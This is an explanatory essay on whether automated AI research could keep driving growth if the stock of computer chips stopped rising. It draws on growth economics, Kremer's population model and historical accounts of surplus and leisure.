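# Whether economic growth from automated research can continue on fixed computing hardware

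## What does it mean to hold computing hardware fixed?

Over long periods, most growth in economic output per person has come from invention and research, as people found better ways to grow food, spin cotton and move goods, and those methods spread. AI systems now do some of this work. If they come to do nearly all of it, the amount of research will depend on how many AI systems can run at once, and therefore on computer chips and how well software uses them. Whether growth could continue if the number of chips stopped rising depends partly on what "continue" and "stopped" mean.

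Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and never gains another. AI systems running on the chips do AI research, but they can change only software: the design of the models, the training methods, the data and the programs built around the models. If each of these AI researchers uses ten chips and the centre gives them 1,000 chips, it can run 100 researchers. If they then find a way to run the same model with half the operations, the same 1,000 chips can run 200 researchers, who all look for the next saving. The next halving takes as long to find as the first if it is twice as hard, and two and a half times as long if it is five times as hard.

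Compute means computing capacity, meaning the chips and the time they run, counted in operations. Software efficiency is the useful AI work that a unit of compute yields, so the halving above doubled it. Effective compute is the product of the two, and in this data centre it can rise only through software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, includes several measurements of such gains. In one, OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating through this loop on a constant amount of hardware.

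### Ideas, chips and output

One foundry's use of a recipe for a stronger alloy doesn't stop other foundries from using it, so economists call the recipe nonrival. A chip is rival because an hour used for a training run can't also be used to serve customers.

Software belongs with the recipes. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) point out in *Hardware and Software* that digital software costs almost nothing to copy, so it can scale up to whatever compute is available. But each copy needs chips to run on. If an AI researcher needs ten chips, a centre with 1,000 chips can go from one copy to 100 by tomorrow, but it can't run more than that.

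This matters so much in growth theory because of its effect on output per person. Suppose 1,000 people harvest 5,000 tonnes of grain, or five tonnes each. Doubling the people, land and ploughs doubles the harvest to 10,000 tonnes, which is still five tonnes each. Giving each farmer more ploughs would raise output per person, but each extra plough would add less than the one before. A better seed raises the yield of every field and only has to be invented once. So lasting growth in output per person needs a flow of new ideas.

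The growth rate is the increase over a year as a share of the level at the start of that year. If output rises from 5 tonnes to 5.1 in a year, it has grown by 2 percent, and at that rate it doubles in about 35 years. According to Growiec and colleagues, world output doubles every 20 to 30 years, while data volume and processing power double every two or three.

Research effort is the total research work done by people and machines in a given period. In one year, 50 people and 100 AI systems that each do the work of two people supply 250 researcher-years. More effort brings more discoveries, but usually with diminishing returns. For example, if the first doubling of crop yields takes 100 researcher-years, the second might take 300 and the third 900. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this pattern in industries from agriculture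 to semiconductors, where stable growth has required ever more research effort.

An elasticity measures how strongly an output depends on one of its inputs. It is the percentage change in the output when that input increases by 1 percent and the other inputs stay the same. If 1 percent more research effort brings half a percent more discoveries a year, the elasticity is 0.5.

The elasticity of substitution is a different measure, of how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, a scarce input such as chips caps output no matter how much there is of the other. In the standard formula, with equal weights on chips and software and an elasticity of one half, ten times the software on the same chips raises output by about 82 percent, and unlimited software at most doubles it. Growiec and colleagues consider a value below one natural for hardware and software across the whole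 economy, though their "hardware" includes muscles and machines as well as chips. The same may or may not hold within AI research.

### Four assumptions under one name

People often run together four assumptions about hardware that lead to very different amounts of compute.

- A fixed stock of chips. Broken chips may get replacements, but the total number of raw operations per second stays level.
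- Fixed chip technology. Next year's chip is no better than this year's. Firms can still buy more of them, and the stock can grow as fast as money and factories allow.
- A fixed yearly budget for chips. Spending stays flat, and the stock still grows, because each year's purchases add to the last and the chips improve.
- A physical limit on computation. The laws of physics cap the operations that a given amount of energy and matter can deliver. The stock of chips may grow enormously before it comes near the cap.

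The easiest mistake is to confuse a flat budget with a flat stock of hardware. Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. At that pace, a firm that spends the same sum every year and scraps nothing would own nine times its first year's compute after five years. If chip technology were frozen, it would still own five times as much. Its stock would level off only when old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived.

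From here on, "fixed hardware" means that the total stock of chips available to AI developers does not grow. The definition uses the total because one company can expand by taking over existing chips. In 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from its rival xAI. Anthropic gained the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but the deal did not change the total. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so together they could have doubled their supply by buying or renting existing chips.

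### What competes for the chips

A developer uses its chips to train the models it will release and to run experiments, which test research ideas by training and measuring trial models. It also uses them to run AI systems that do research and to serve paying customers. These last two uses are both inference compute, the compute used to run models that are already trained.

Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how compute is split between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers.

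The training run that produces a released model takes up a small share of research and development spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6 and 12.3 percent for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for models that were never released. The final run's share of computing operations may differ from its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs or after failed jobs.

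AI systems that help with research are using a larger share of the chips. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that pace, their use would grow by a factor of about 4,000 in a year, which no plausible supply of chips could support without very large software gains.

A company with a growing stock of chips can add both AI researchers and experiments, but with a fixed stock it has to choose between uses. If the data centre with 10,000 chips moves another 1,000 to its AI researchers, it gets 100 more of them and loses 1,000 chips' worth of experiments, training or revenue. Moving compute between uses can increase research only up to a point. Had Anthropic turned away every customer in 2025 and given their compute to research, its research compute would have had a one-time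 rise of about two thirds, with no income to pay for it. Putting idle chips to work also helps only until every chip is running all the time. After that, only software that does more with each operation can raise the supply of research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat training compute, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as separate inputs, any one of which could hold back the others.

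### Why assume it at all?

The usual reason for holding hardware fixed is that software can improve faster. A chip factory takes years to build, while a software improvement can be in use within weeks. Sceptics of very fast AI progress tend to point to the time it takes to design and make better chips. Forethought holds hardware constant to ask whether progress could still be very fast through a feedback loop that involves no manufacturing. This assumption is conservative, because if software alone can sustain acceleration, software and more chips can do so more easily. Forethought expects hardware to keep growing once AI systems can do all AI research.

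Shortages are another reason. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints on compute. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, roughly as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. Epoch AI expects yearly AI investment to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. It calculates that if the leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's, quadrupling it each year would require investment to more than double annually. If investment started at 1 percent of world output and doubled every year, it would exceed half of world output in six years.

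Given that arithmetic, a slowdown is likely at some point, though perhaps not soon. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) draws on Anthropic's building programme to argue that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Even if a shortage of capital kept spending flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years.

Governments might use laws or treaties to fix the number of chips, or the amount that goes to AI. Most proposals for governing AI already target hardware, as Forethought notes, for instance by tracking chips or by requiring safety tests above a compute threshold. Software could still improve under a cap on chips, so the cap's effect would depend heavily on how much software can improve without more hardware.

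For now, the stock of AI chips is growing very fast. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak rate of low-precision operations with that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. Epoch AI finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

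Chip sales have kept rising in 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and finds no statistically significant evidence of a further slowdown since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, a tenth of the total that manufacturers worldwide had sold by the end of 2025. Real data centres are growing quickly, unlike the hypothetical one that never gains a chip. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

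Buyers also plan to keep adding hardware. Anthropic has about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to its amended filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In the same filing, Anthropic stated that AI might "imminently" accelerate its own progress dramatically. Because chips and automated research are increasing together, holding the chips constant is a way to work out how much the research could do alone.

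In practice, the assumption of fixed hardware is realistic only over short periods. Epoch AI reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, or about 8 percent a month and 27 percent a quarter. A fixed stock is therefore a fair approximation for a burst of software progress that lasts a few weeks. Over a year, the assumption is hypothetical unless something stops the supply of new chips. Counting operations can also miss much of what a stock of chips can do, since the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year.

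### Three senses of "continue"

Suppose the data centre's software efficiency starts at 1 and rises by one unit every year, reaching 11 after ten years. Efficiency will eventually pass any given level, but its growth rate falls from 100 percent in the first year to 10 percent in the tenth, and keeps falling towards zero.

If efficiency doubles every year, it reaches 1,024 times its starting level after ten years. Economists usually use "sustained growth" to mean growth at a steady percentage rate like this. It is much harder for researchers to achieve than progress that merely never stops, because each year's gain has to be twice the previous year's.

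Progress can also speed up. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, efficiency reaches 1,024 times its starting level just before the end of the second year. The pattern would produce infinitely many doublings by the end of month 24, which no machine could deliver, so this kind of acceleration must eventually end. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. They call it self-sustaining acceleration when the growth rate rises as the technology improves, with no growth in inputs from outside the loop.

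In their model of research, the growth rate falls, stays constant or rises, depending on how strongly better technology feeds back into further discovery. They call a falling growth rate "fizzling out", although efficiency may still rise without limit, as it does when it gains one unit a year. Efficiency may also approach a ceiling. If it started at 1, gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on would keep it below 2 however long the research went on. A constant growth rate needs an exact balance, and any small change in the feedback would make the rate rise or fall. The strength of the feedback can itself change as technology advances, so a period of acceleration may end in a slow climb or at a ceiling.

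## How have surplus and leisure helped science drive growth?

For most of human history, discoveries led to more research mainly by increasing the food supply. Suppose a village has 100 farming families, and each needs a tonne of grain a year to eat and replant. If they harvest 105 tonnes, the five-tonne surplus can feed five families who don't farm. Then someone works out how to irrigate the fields, and the harvest rises to 130 tonnes. The village can now feed 30 families of smiths, priests and scribes. If one of them invents a better plough, the harvest and the surplus grow again.

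The villagers might raise more children instead. As new families settle on the same land, each adds less to the harvest than the one before, until the average falls back to a tonne per family and no surplus is left. Nobody has more free time than before the irrigation, but there are more people to have ideas. A surplus can therefore increase research effort either by freeing time or by adding people. Philosophers and archaeologists have mostly written about free time, while economists have mostly studied population.

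### Priests, philosophers and clerks

Aristotle gave an early version of the free-time account in the fourth century BC, in Book I of the *Metaphysics*. He wrote that people first invented the arts that meet their needs, then the arts that give pleasure, and finally, where they had leisure, the sciences that do neither. His example was mathematics, which he thought began in Egypt because the priests had time to spare. Heath (1921), in *From Thales to Euclid*, notes that Aristotle does not mention Babylon, which also had priests and mathematics.

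Aristotle's account explains how a surplus of food leads to science, but not how science raises the next harvest, because the sciences he had in mind serve no practical purpose. Egypt also fits his account poorly, since the mathematics that survives from there is mostly practical work such as measuring land. Herodotus, writing a century before Aristotle, traced geometry to the need to remeasure fields after the Nile had washed part of them away.

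In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith treated science as a job like any other. As a society advances, he wrote, philosophy becomes the main or only occupation of one class of people. It then divides into branches, and each philosopher becomes more expert in a narrower field, so the total amount of science grows. Smith also credited many inventions to ordinary workers. In one of his stories, a boy had the job of opening and closing a valve on an early steam engine. He wanted time to play, which the job didn't allow, so he tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine, and the valve then opened and closed without him.

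In *The Urban Revolution*, the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe (1950) described how farming surpluses came to support full-time specialists. Early farming villages, usually of 200 to 400 people, grew slightly more than they ate, but not enough to support a resident who produced no food. A village that couldn't feed a smith all year could feed one for a week, so Childe supposed that the first full-time specialists travelled from village to village. About 5,000 years ago, irrigation farming along the Nile, the Indus, and the Tigris and Euphrates began to produce enough food for specialists to settle in one place. The cities of Sumer, in what is now Iraq, grew to between 7,000 and 20,000 people. Each peasant gave up a tiny surplus as tithe or tax, and the temple stored it in a granary.

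The priests had to keep track of the surplus grain, so they developed writing and numerals. What Childe calls "leisured clerks" then used these to work out arithmetic, geometry and astronomy. Astronomy gave the early civilisations a calendar, which rulers used to time the farming year, so science that a food surplus had supported was now helping to produce food.

The effect on farming was weak, though. Childe notes that Egyptian peasants kept using wood and stone tools after craftsmen had metal ones. He adds that the Maya built cities and devised an accurate calendar without metal, ploughs, wheels or animals bred for food. They farmed by burning clearings in the forest, much as villagers in Stone Age Europe had. Better farming technology therefore can't fully explain the rise of cities and science.

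### Leisure and paid research

Leisure is time that people don't need for earning a living and can use as they like. Henry Cavendish, who had inherited a fortune, spent some of his leisure measuring the density of the Earth in 1798. By contrast, a company chemist does research for an employer who pays for discoveries. Childe's clerks fall somewhere in between, since the temple fed them to do its accounts and the science grew out of that work.

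How much research a surplus produces depends on whether it goes to leisure or to a research budget. People spend most of their leisure on other things, so a society that doubles its free time may get little more science. A research budget buys research effort directly, at the going wage, and it can grow when discoveries are profitable. But someone has to decide to spend the money, and they usually expect a return.

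Free time by itself has often produced little technical progress. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in the 1960s that many hunter-gatherers needed only a few hours a day to find food and had plenty of leisure. Critics replied that his figures left out the work of preparing food and making tools. But even if Sahlins was right, technology advanced extremely slowly for almost all of the 200,000 years that modern humans have existed, according to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, and many foraging societies still used Stone Age techniques when they came into contact with the modern world.

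Free time seems to matter more to people who already have skills and equipment. In *Slack Time and Innovation* (2018), Agrawal, Catalini, Goldfarb and Luo found that more projects appeared on Kickstarter, a website where inventors and artists raise money from the public, when local universities were on holiday. This is good evidence that free time helps people start projects, but it doesn't show whether more free time would raise a country's growth rate. The students also had training, computers and a source of funds that a Neolithic farmer lacked.

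### More people, more ideas

The population version of the account does not require leisure. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many discoveries, and everyone can use them.

In Kremer's model, output *Y* depends on the level of technology *A*, the population *p* and a fixed amount of land, which he sets to one:

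*Y* = *A* × *p*^α

The exponent α lies between zero and one, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Dividing by *p* gives income per person, *y* = *A* × *p*^(α−1). Kremer then follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population rises when income per person is above a certain level, *ȳ*, and falls when it is below. Population therefore settles at the size that brings income to exactly that level:

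*p* = (*A* / *ȳ*)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 10 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 33 percent more people, who are no richer than before.

The last assumption concerns research. Technology grows at the rate *g* × *p*, where *g* is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, it follows that

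growth rate of *p* = *g* × *p* / (1−α)

In this model, a larger population grows at a higher percentage rate. If 100 million people increase by 0.05 percent a year, 200 million increase by 0.1 percent. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and growth would become infinite at a definite date if nothing intervened.

Kremer also tried a more conservative assumption, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage. Population growth still speeds up. With α at two thirds, doubling the population raises its growth rate by about 59 percent instead of 100 percent.

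To test the model, Kremer assembled estimates of world population going back a million years. Most of the estimates for years before 1900 come from a 1978 historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones.

| Year | World population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
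| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across the 37 periods Kremer studied, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. Population size alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. When he gave more weight to longer periods, because their averages are less noisy, that share fell to 62 percent, but the increase in growth per billion people hardly changed.

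In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and extended it to conclude, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, and the world has a little over eight billion people.

Kremer's model applies to the whole world, or to regions with no contact at all. Populous countries have often been poor and have invented little, but Kremer argues that ideas cross borders, so a country's wealth depends on how well it uses inventions from everywhere. Belgium, for example, is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology that others invented.

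### Regions that the sea cut off

When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between continents and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island nearby. If people were initially spread evenly, the regions with more land had more people, and Kremer's model implies that they should have advanced faster.

By 1500 the regions ranked as he expected. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas came next, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya and about 0.36 people per square kilometre. Mainland Australia was inhabited by hunter-gatherers, at about 0.026 people per square kilometre. The people of Tasmania lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island is only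 about 680 square kilometres, and its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the four regions that still had people would have fallen into this order by chance one time in 24. With Flinders Island included, the chance falls to one in 120.

Those odds apply only if land area affects technology solely through the number of people. But a bigger region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which Jared Diamond later used in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) to help explain Eurasia's lead.

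Kremer's model matches the order of the regions' population densities better than their sizes. To produce the Old World's density by 1500, Kremer had to assume an effect of population on growth more than six times as large as the one in his world data. Even then, the model predicted about 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated density. Kremer suggests that errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality may explain part of the gap. The comparison is decent evidence that isolation and small populations slow invention, but it is a poor basis for estimating an exact rate.

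### Richer families, fewer children

In Kremer's simple model, nobody gets richer, because population grows at once to absorb every improvement in technology. Real populations take time to grow, so as technology improves faster and faster, births eventually can't keep up and some of the gain raises income per person.

Higher income then changes how many children people have. In poor societies, more food meant that more children were born and survived, but parents in rich societies tend to have fewer children. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Kremer cites several explanations for it, including the greater value of parents' time, especially women's, when wages are high, and the spread of education. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and is now below 1 percent.

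Higher output used to lead to more people, and so to more potential inventors. A better harvest still makes people richer, but it no longer leads them to have more children. Research effort kept growing because governments, universities and companies paid a larger share of people to do research.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated the effective number of researchers in the United States by dividing the country's research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. By that measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while the population slightly more than doubled.

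Yet the economy's productivity growth rate fell by almost half over the period. Bloom and his co-authors define research productivity as this growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year, which halves it roughly every 13 years.

They found the same pattern in individual technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a regularity known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Crop yields, too, kept rising only because research on seeds increased greatly.

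Part of the decline may come from how they measured it. Companies sometimes duplicate their rivals' research, and some research improves life in ways that productivity statistics miss. But such errors would have to be very large to account for a 41-fold decline, and the evidence from chips and crops doesn't depend on national statistics.

If research productivity keeps halving every 13 years, steady growth requires research effort to double every 13 years. If 1 percent of workers do research today and the workforce stays the same size, every worker would be a researcher after about 86 years. A rising share of researchers can therefore replace population growth for a long time, but not indefinitely. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI able to do human work would again let greater output lead to more workers, because investment can add AI workers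 directly.

### Surplus and the institutions that collect it

The economist Harry Pearson (1957) argued in *The Economy has no Surplus* that a society has a surplus only when it sets goods aside for a purpose. He called this a relative surplus. He denied that absolute surpluses exist, meaning whatever remains after a society has met its biological needs. The village at the start of this section, by contrast, had a surplus as soon as it harvested more than 100 tonnes.

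He argues in part that nobody can say what a whole society needs to survive. The population of India and Pakistan grew from 306 million in 1921 to about 438 million in 1951, even though the diet was already very poor, and experts did not fully understand how the land had fed them. Even the poorest societies known to anthropologists dance, sing and fight wars without waiting until everyone has enough to eat.

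Pearson also thought archaeologists argued in a circle. They saw temples and traders, inferred that a surplus must have existed to support them, and then explained the temples and traders by the surplus. But a society can support such things without growing more food. In the biblical story, Joseph can store Egypt's grain in good years for use in bad ones because he has the authority to collect it. In classical Athens, rich citizens had to pay for warships and religious performances, and gained prestige by doing so. "There are always and everywhere potential surpluses available," Pearson wrote, and what matters is whether institutions exist to draw on them.

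Pearson was right that extra food doesn't turn into scholars by itself, but productivity still limits how many specialists a society can support. A village that harvests 105 tonnes can't feed 30 families of specialists for long unless its farmers go hungry, however powerful its priests are. Pearson accepted that better technology could have important social effects. His objection works against the claim that surplus came first and institutions followed, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that higher output raises the amount that institutions can collect.

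Mayshar, Moav and Pascali tested a related idea with data in *The Origin of the State* (2022). They argue that the type of crop mattered more than the size of the harvest. Farmers must harvest grain within a short season and then store it, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Cassava can stay in the ground until a family needs it and rots soon after being dug up, so a ruler would find it hard to tax, however much the land produced.

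In their data on past societies, complex hierarchies arose where cereals were much more productive than roots and tubers. The general productivity of the land had no such effect. They also point out that rulers could tax farmers who had no surplus, which would leave the farmers with less to live on and reduce their numbers over time.

This finding changes an important step in Childe's account. Irrigation helped support clerks in Sumer partly because the extra food was barley and wheat, which a temple could collect and keep for years. The same improvement in a cassava-growing region might have led to more people but no clerks. Kremer's version is less affected, since it depends only on the extra people.

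### Culture, institutions and the early numbers

Population and food supply also don't explain well where modern growth began. According to the estimates Kremer used, China had about 225 million people in 1750 and Europe had 140 million, but the Industrial Revolution started in Britain.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr explains how science came to drive growth largely through culture. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that educated Europeans between about 1500 and 1700 came to believe that people could understand nature and use that understanding to improve their lives. Scholars wrote to one another across borders and competed for reputation. Because Europe was divided into many states, a thinker persecuted by one ruler could often move to another state. On this view, the number of potential inventors mattered less than what they believed, whom they could talk to and whether anyone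 would stop them.

Kremer concedes much of this. He writes that over short periods, and between countries, differences in research per person often matter more than differences in population, but he claims that these differences average out over thousands of years. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly treat culture and institutions as corrections to the population account. They think institutions influenced which countries industrialised first, and they put some weight on the possibility that the population account is wrong.

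Averaging works only if institutions improve and decay independently of growth. If printing, universities and scientific societies made each researcher permanently more productive, the acceleration after 1700 may be due as much to them as to the number of people. World population data can't separate the two effects, because institutions improved as population rose.

The data also have problems. McEvedy and Jones estimate a world population of 7 million for 4000 BC, while the ecologist Edward Deevey put it at 86.5 million. The estimates Kremer lists for about AD 1 range from 133 million to 300 million. In a survey of long-run estimates on Equitable Growth's website, J. Bradford De Long warns that authorities who agree may still be wrong. Later series often share the same sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book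 *What We Owe the Future*, traces the economist Angus Maddison's estimates before 1500 largely to McEvedy and Jones. De Long's own estimates of world output rely on Kremer's population figures.

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the estimates from before about 1500 are too unreliable to show that growth sped up smoothly over thousands of years. The record might equally reflect a few separate jumps, such as the Industrial Revolution, each with its own causes.

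Kremer's own table partly supports this doubt. Between 4000 BC and AD 1, world population grew by about 0.08 percent a year on average. Over the next 1,500 years it grew by about 0.06 percent a year, although far more people were alive to invent things. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests explain part of the slowdown, but growth had also been slow in the centuries before them.

Kremer anticipated some of these criticisms. Random errors should hide the relationship rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast. He found the same upward relationship in three other sets of estimates, including Deevey's. The increase in population growth over the longest periods is also too large for measurement errors to explain. Growth averaged less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC and 0.037 percent over the following 10,000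 years.

Growth clearly sped up between the Ice Age and the twentieth century, and larger populations probably contributed. The evidence is much weaker for Kremer's law, which ties the growth rate to the number of people at every date. If that law held throughout, a new way of multiplying researchers should make growth accelerate again. But if Garfinkel's account of separate jumps is closer to the truth, we can infer much less from the past about what more researchers would do.

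## What takes the place of surplus and leisure for machine researchers?

A better harvest could let a farming village do more research by feeding more people or by freeing some of them from farm work. AI systems instead need electricity and time on a chip, and someone has to decide how much of that time goes to research. Most of the human account therefore has an equivalent for machines, though part of it no longer applies when the number of chips stops growing.

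| In the human account | For AI researchers | With no new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The stock of chips | Fixed, as land is in Kremer's model |
| Food | Electricity and chip time | Capped by the number of chips |
| Better seeds and ploughs | Software that needs fewer operations | Still works |
| Population | Copies that can run at once | Grows only with software efficiency |
| Surplus that feeds more people | Revenue that buys more chips | Stops working |
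| Free time and research budgets | The share of compute assigned to research | Works until the share reaches 100 percent |
| Discoveries that raise the harvest | Discoveries that make a copy cheaper to run | Still works, for AI software only |

Growth on a fixed input has a precedent in Kremer's model, where population grew on a constant amount of land. Here, chips take the place of land, and software efficiency takes the place of crop yields. But the same percentage improvement supports a smaller increase in AI copies than in people. With the values used earlier, a 10 percent improvement in farming technology eventually supported 33 percent more people, partly because the additional people also farmed. AI copies on fixed hardware can't add chips, so a 10 percent gain in software efficiency supports only 10 percent more copies.

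Surplus matters much less if the total stock of chips is fixed. A company with money left over would normally buy more chips, much as a village with spare grain could feed another smith. With a fixed stock, it can only outbid other users for chips that already exist. It might hire more people, but its spending can't add to the world's supply of AI researchers the way better software can.

Better technology can increase the number of machine researchers faster and more reliably than it increased human populations. Human populations took generations to grow into a larger food supply, and families had fewer children once they became rich. Engineers can start extra copies of a more efficient model within minutes, and growing richer gives them no reason to start fewer. They can also stop a copy and restart it a month later.

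Machine researchers' discoveries also feed back into research more directly than those of Childe's temple clerks, whose geometry and astronomy did little for the harvest for a long time. Once engineers install a way to run an AI model with less computation, the same hardware can run more AI researchers. This holds only for discoveries about AI software. A new drug invented by an AI system may do a lot of good, but it doesn't let fixed hardware run more copies of the system.

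### Moving compute and saving compute

If a machine can run 1,000 copies of an AI system, with 100 doing research and 900 serving customers, its owner can raise the research share from 10 to 50 percent and have 500 copies doing research, five times as many as before. The owner can't get another fivefold increase this way, because moving all the remaining copies to research would only double the number to 1,000, the most the machine can run.

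Now suppose the owner keeps the share at 50 percent, and the researchers find a way to run each copy with half the operations. The machine can run 2,000 copies, so 1,000 do research. The next halving makes it 2,000 researchers, and after ten halvings there are 512,000. If the machine first ran *N* copies, a share *s* of them does research, and the cost of a copy has halved *k* times, then

number of AI researchers = *s* × *N* × 2^*k*

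The share *s* can never exceed one, while *k* can rise for as long as researchers keep finding savings.

A one-time increase in the share is still worth having, because five times as many researchers will probably find the next saving sooner. But it doesn't make the amount of research keep growing.

A company decides exactly what work its chips do, so choosing how much of their time goes to research is more like setting a research budget than giving people leisure.

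OpenAI's researchers already use a lot of compute in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes them using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, with usage growing faster than on the company's other teams. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day to run agents, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, the total over 250 working days would be more than $150,000. Chip supplies were growing at the same time, so not all of this compute had to come from other work.

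Agents' use of research compute can grow fast at first because it starts from almost nothing. If a company gives agents 0.2 percent of its research compute in January and 20 percent in July, their share rises 100-fold in six months. After that it can rise at most fivefold, and a full fivefold rise would leave no compute for experiments or for training new models.

OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to increase more slowly than its use of agents, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Its agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

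### More copies or more skills

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that rising efficiency is the closest thing to population growth among AI researchers, because the same chips supply more research labour when each unit of compute does more research. Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all. On fixed hardware, automating a wider range of tasks can't keep research growing by itself, though AI companies often present it as a sign that research is accelerating.

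Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough compute for AI systems that do the work of 300 more. If the AI systems can do half of the tasks, the people all work on the other half, which gets only a third as much effort as the AI systems' half and delays the rest. Once the AI systems can do three quarters of the tasks, the people can all work on the last quarter, so every task gets equal effort and the laboratory gets as much done as it would with 400 human researchers.

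If the AI systems then learn to do 90 percent of the tasks, the same compute is spread over more of them, so each task gets less AI effort. Some of the people go back to tasks that AI systems can do, and the total is still 400. Doubling efficiency would raise the total to 700.

New skills are valuable up to that point because they free people for the work that only people can do. Efficiency gains also eventually stop being useful without new skills. If some tasks always require a person, the laboratory will eventually have far more AI labour than it can use, because the same 100 people must do all of those tasks. Sustained acceleration in Tadepalli's model therefore requires both skills and efficiency to improve fast enough.

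Every copy of an AI model lacks whatever skills the model lacks. Human population growth had this problem to a lesser degree, because a child can grow up to be a farmer, a smith or a mathematician, so more people usually meant more of every skill. The standard growth model adds up research effort without regard to who supplies it, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, who gives this example, finds it implausible, and the same doubt applies to large numbers of mediocre machine researchers.

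### Could machines reinvest in better minds?

The human record may also be a poor guide because AI systems could improve their own minds in ways people couldn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that agriculture, science and computers all led to further discoveries, even though people couldn't use the gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic way they think. He argues that machine knowledge should grow much faster than human knowledge did, because AI systems could make all three kinds of improvement.

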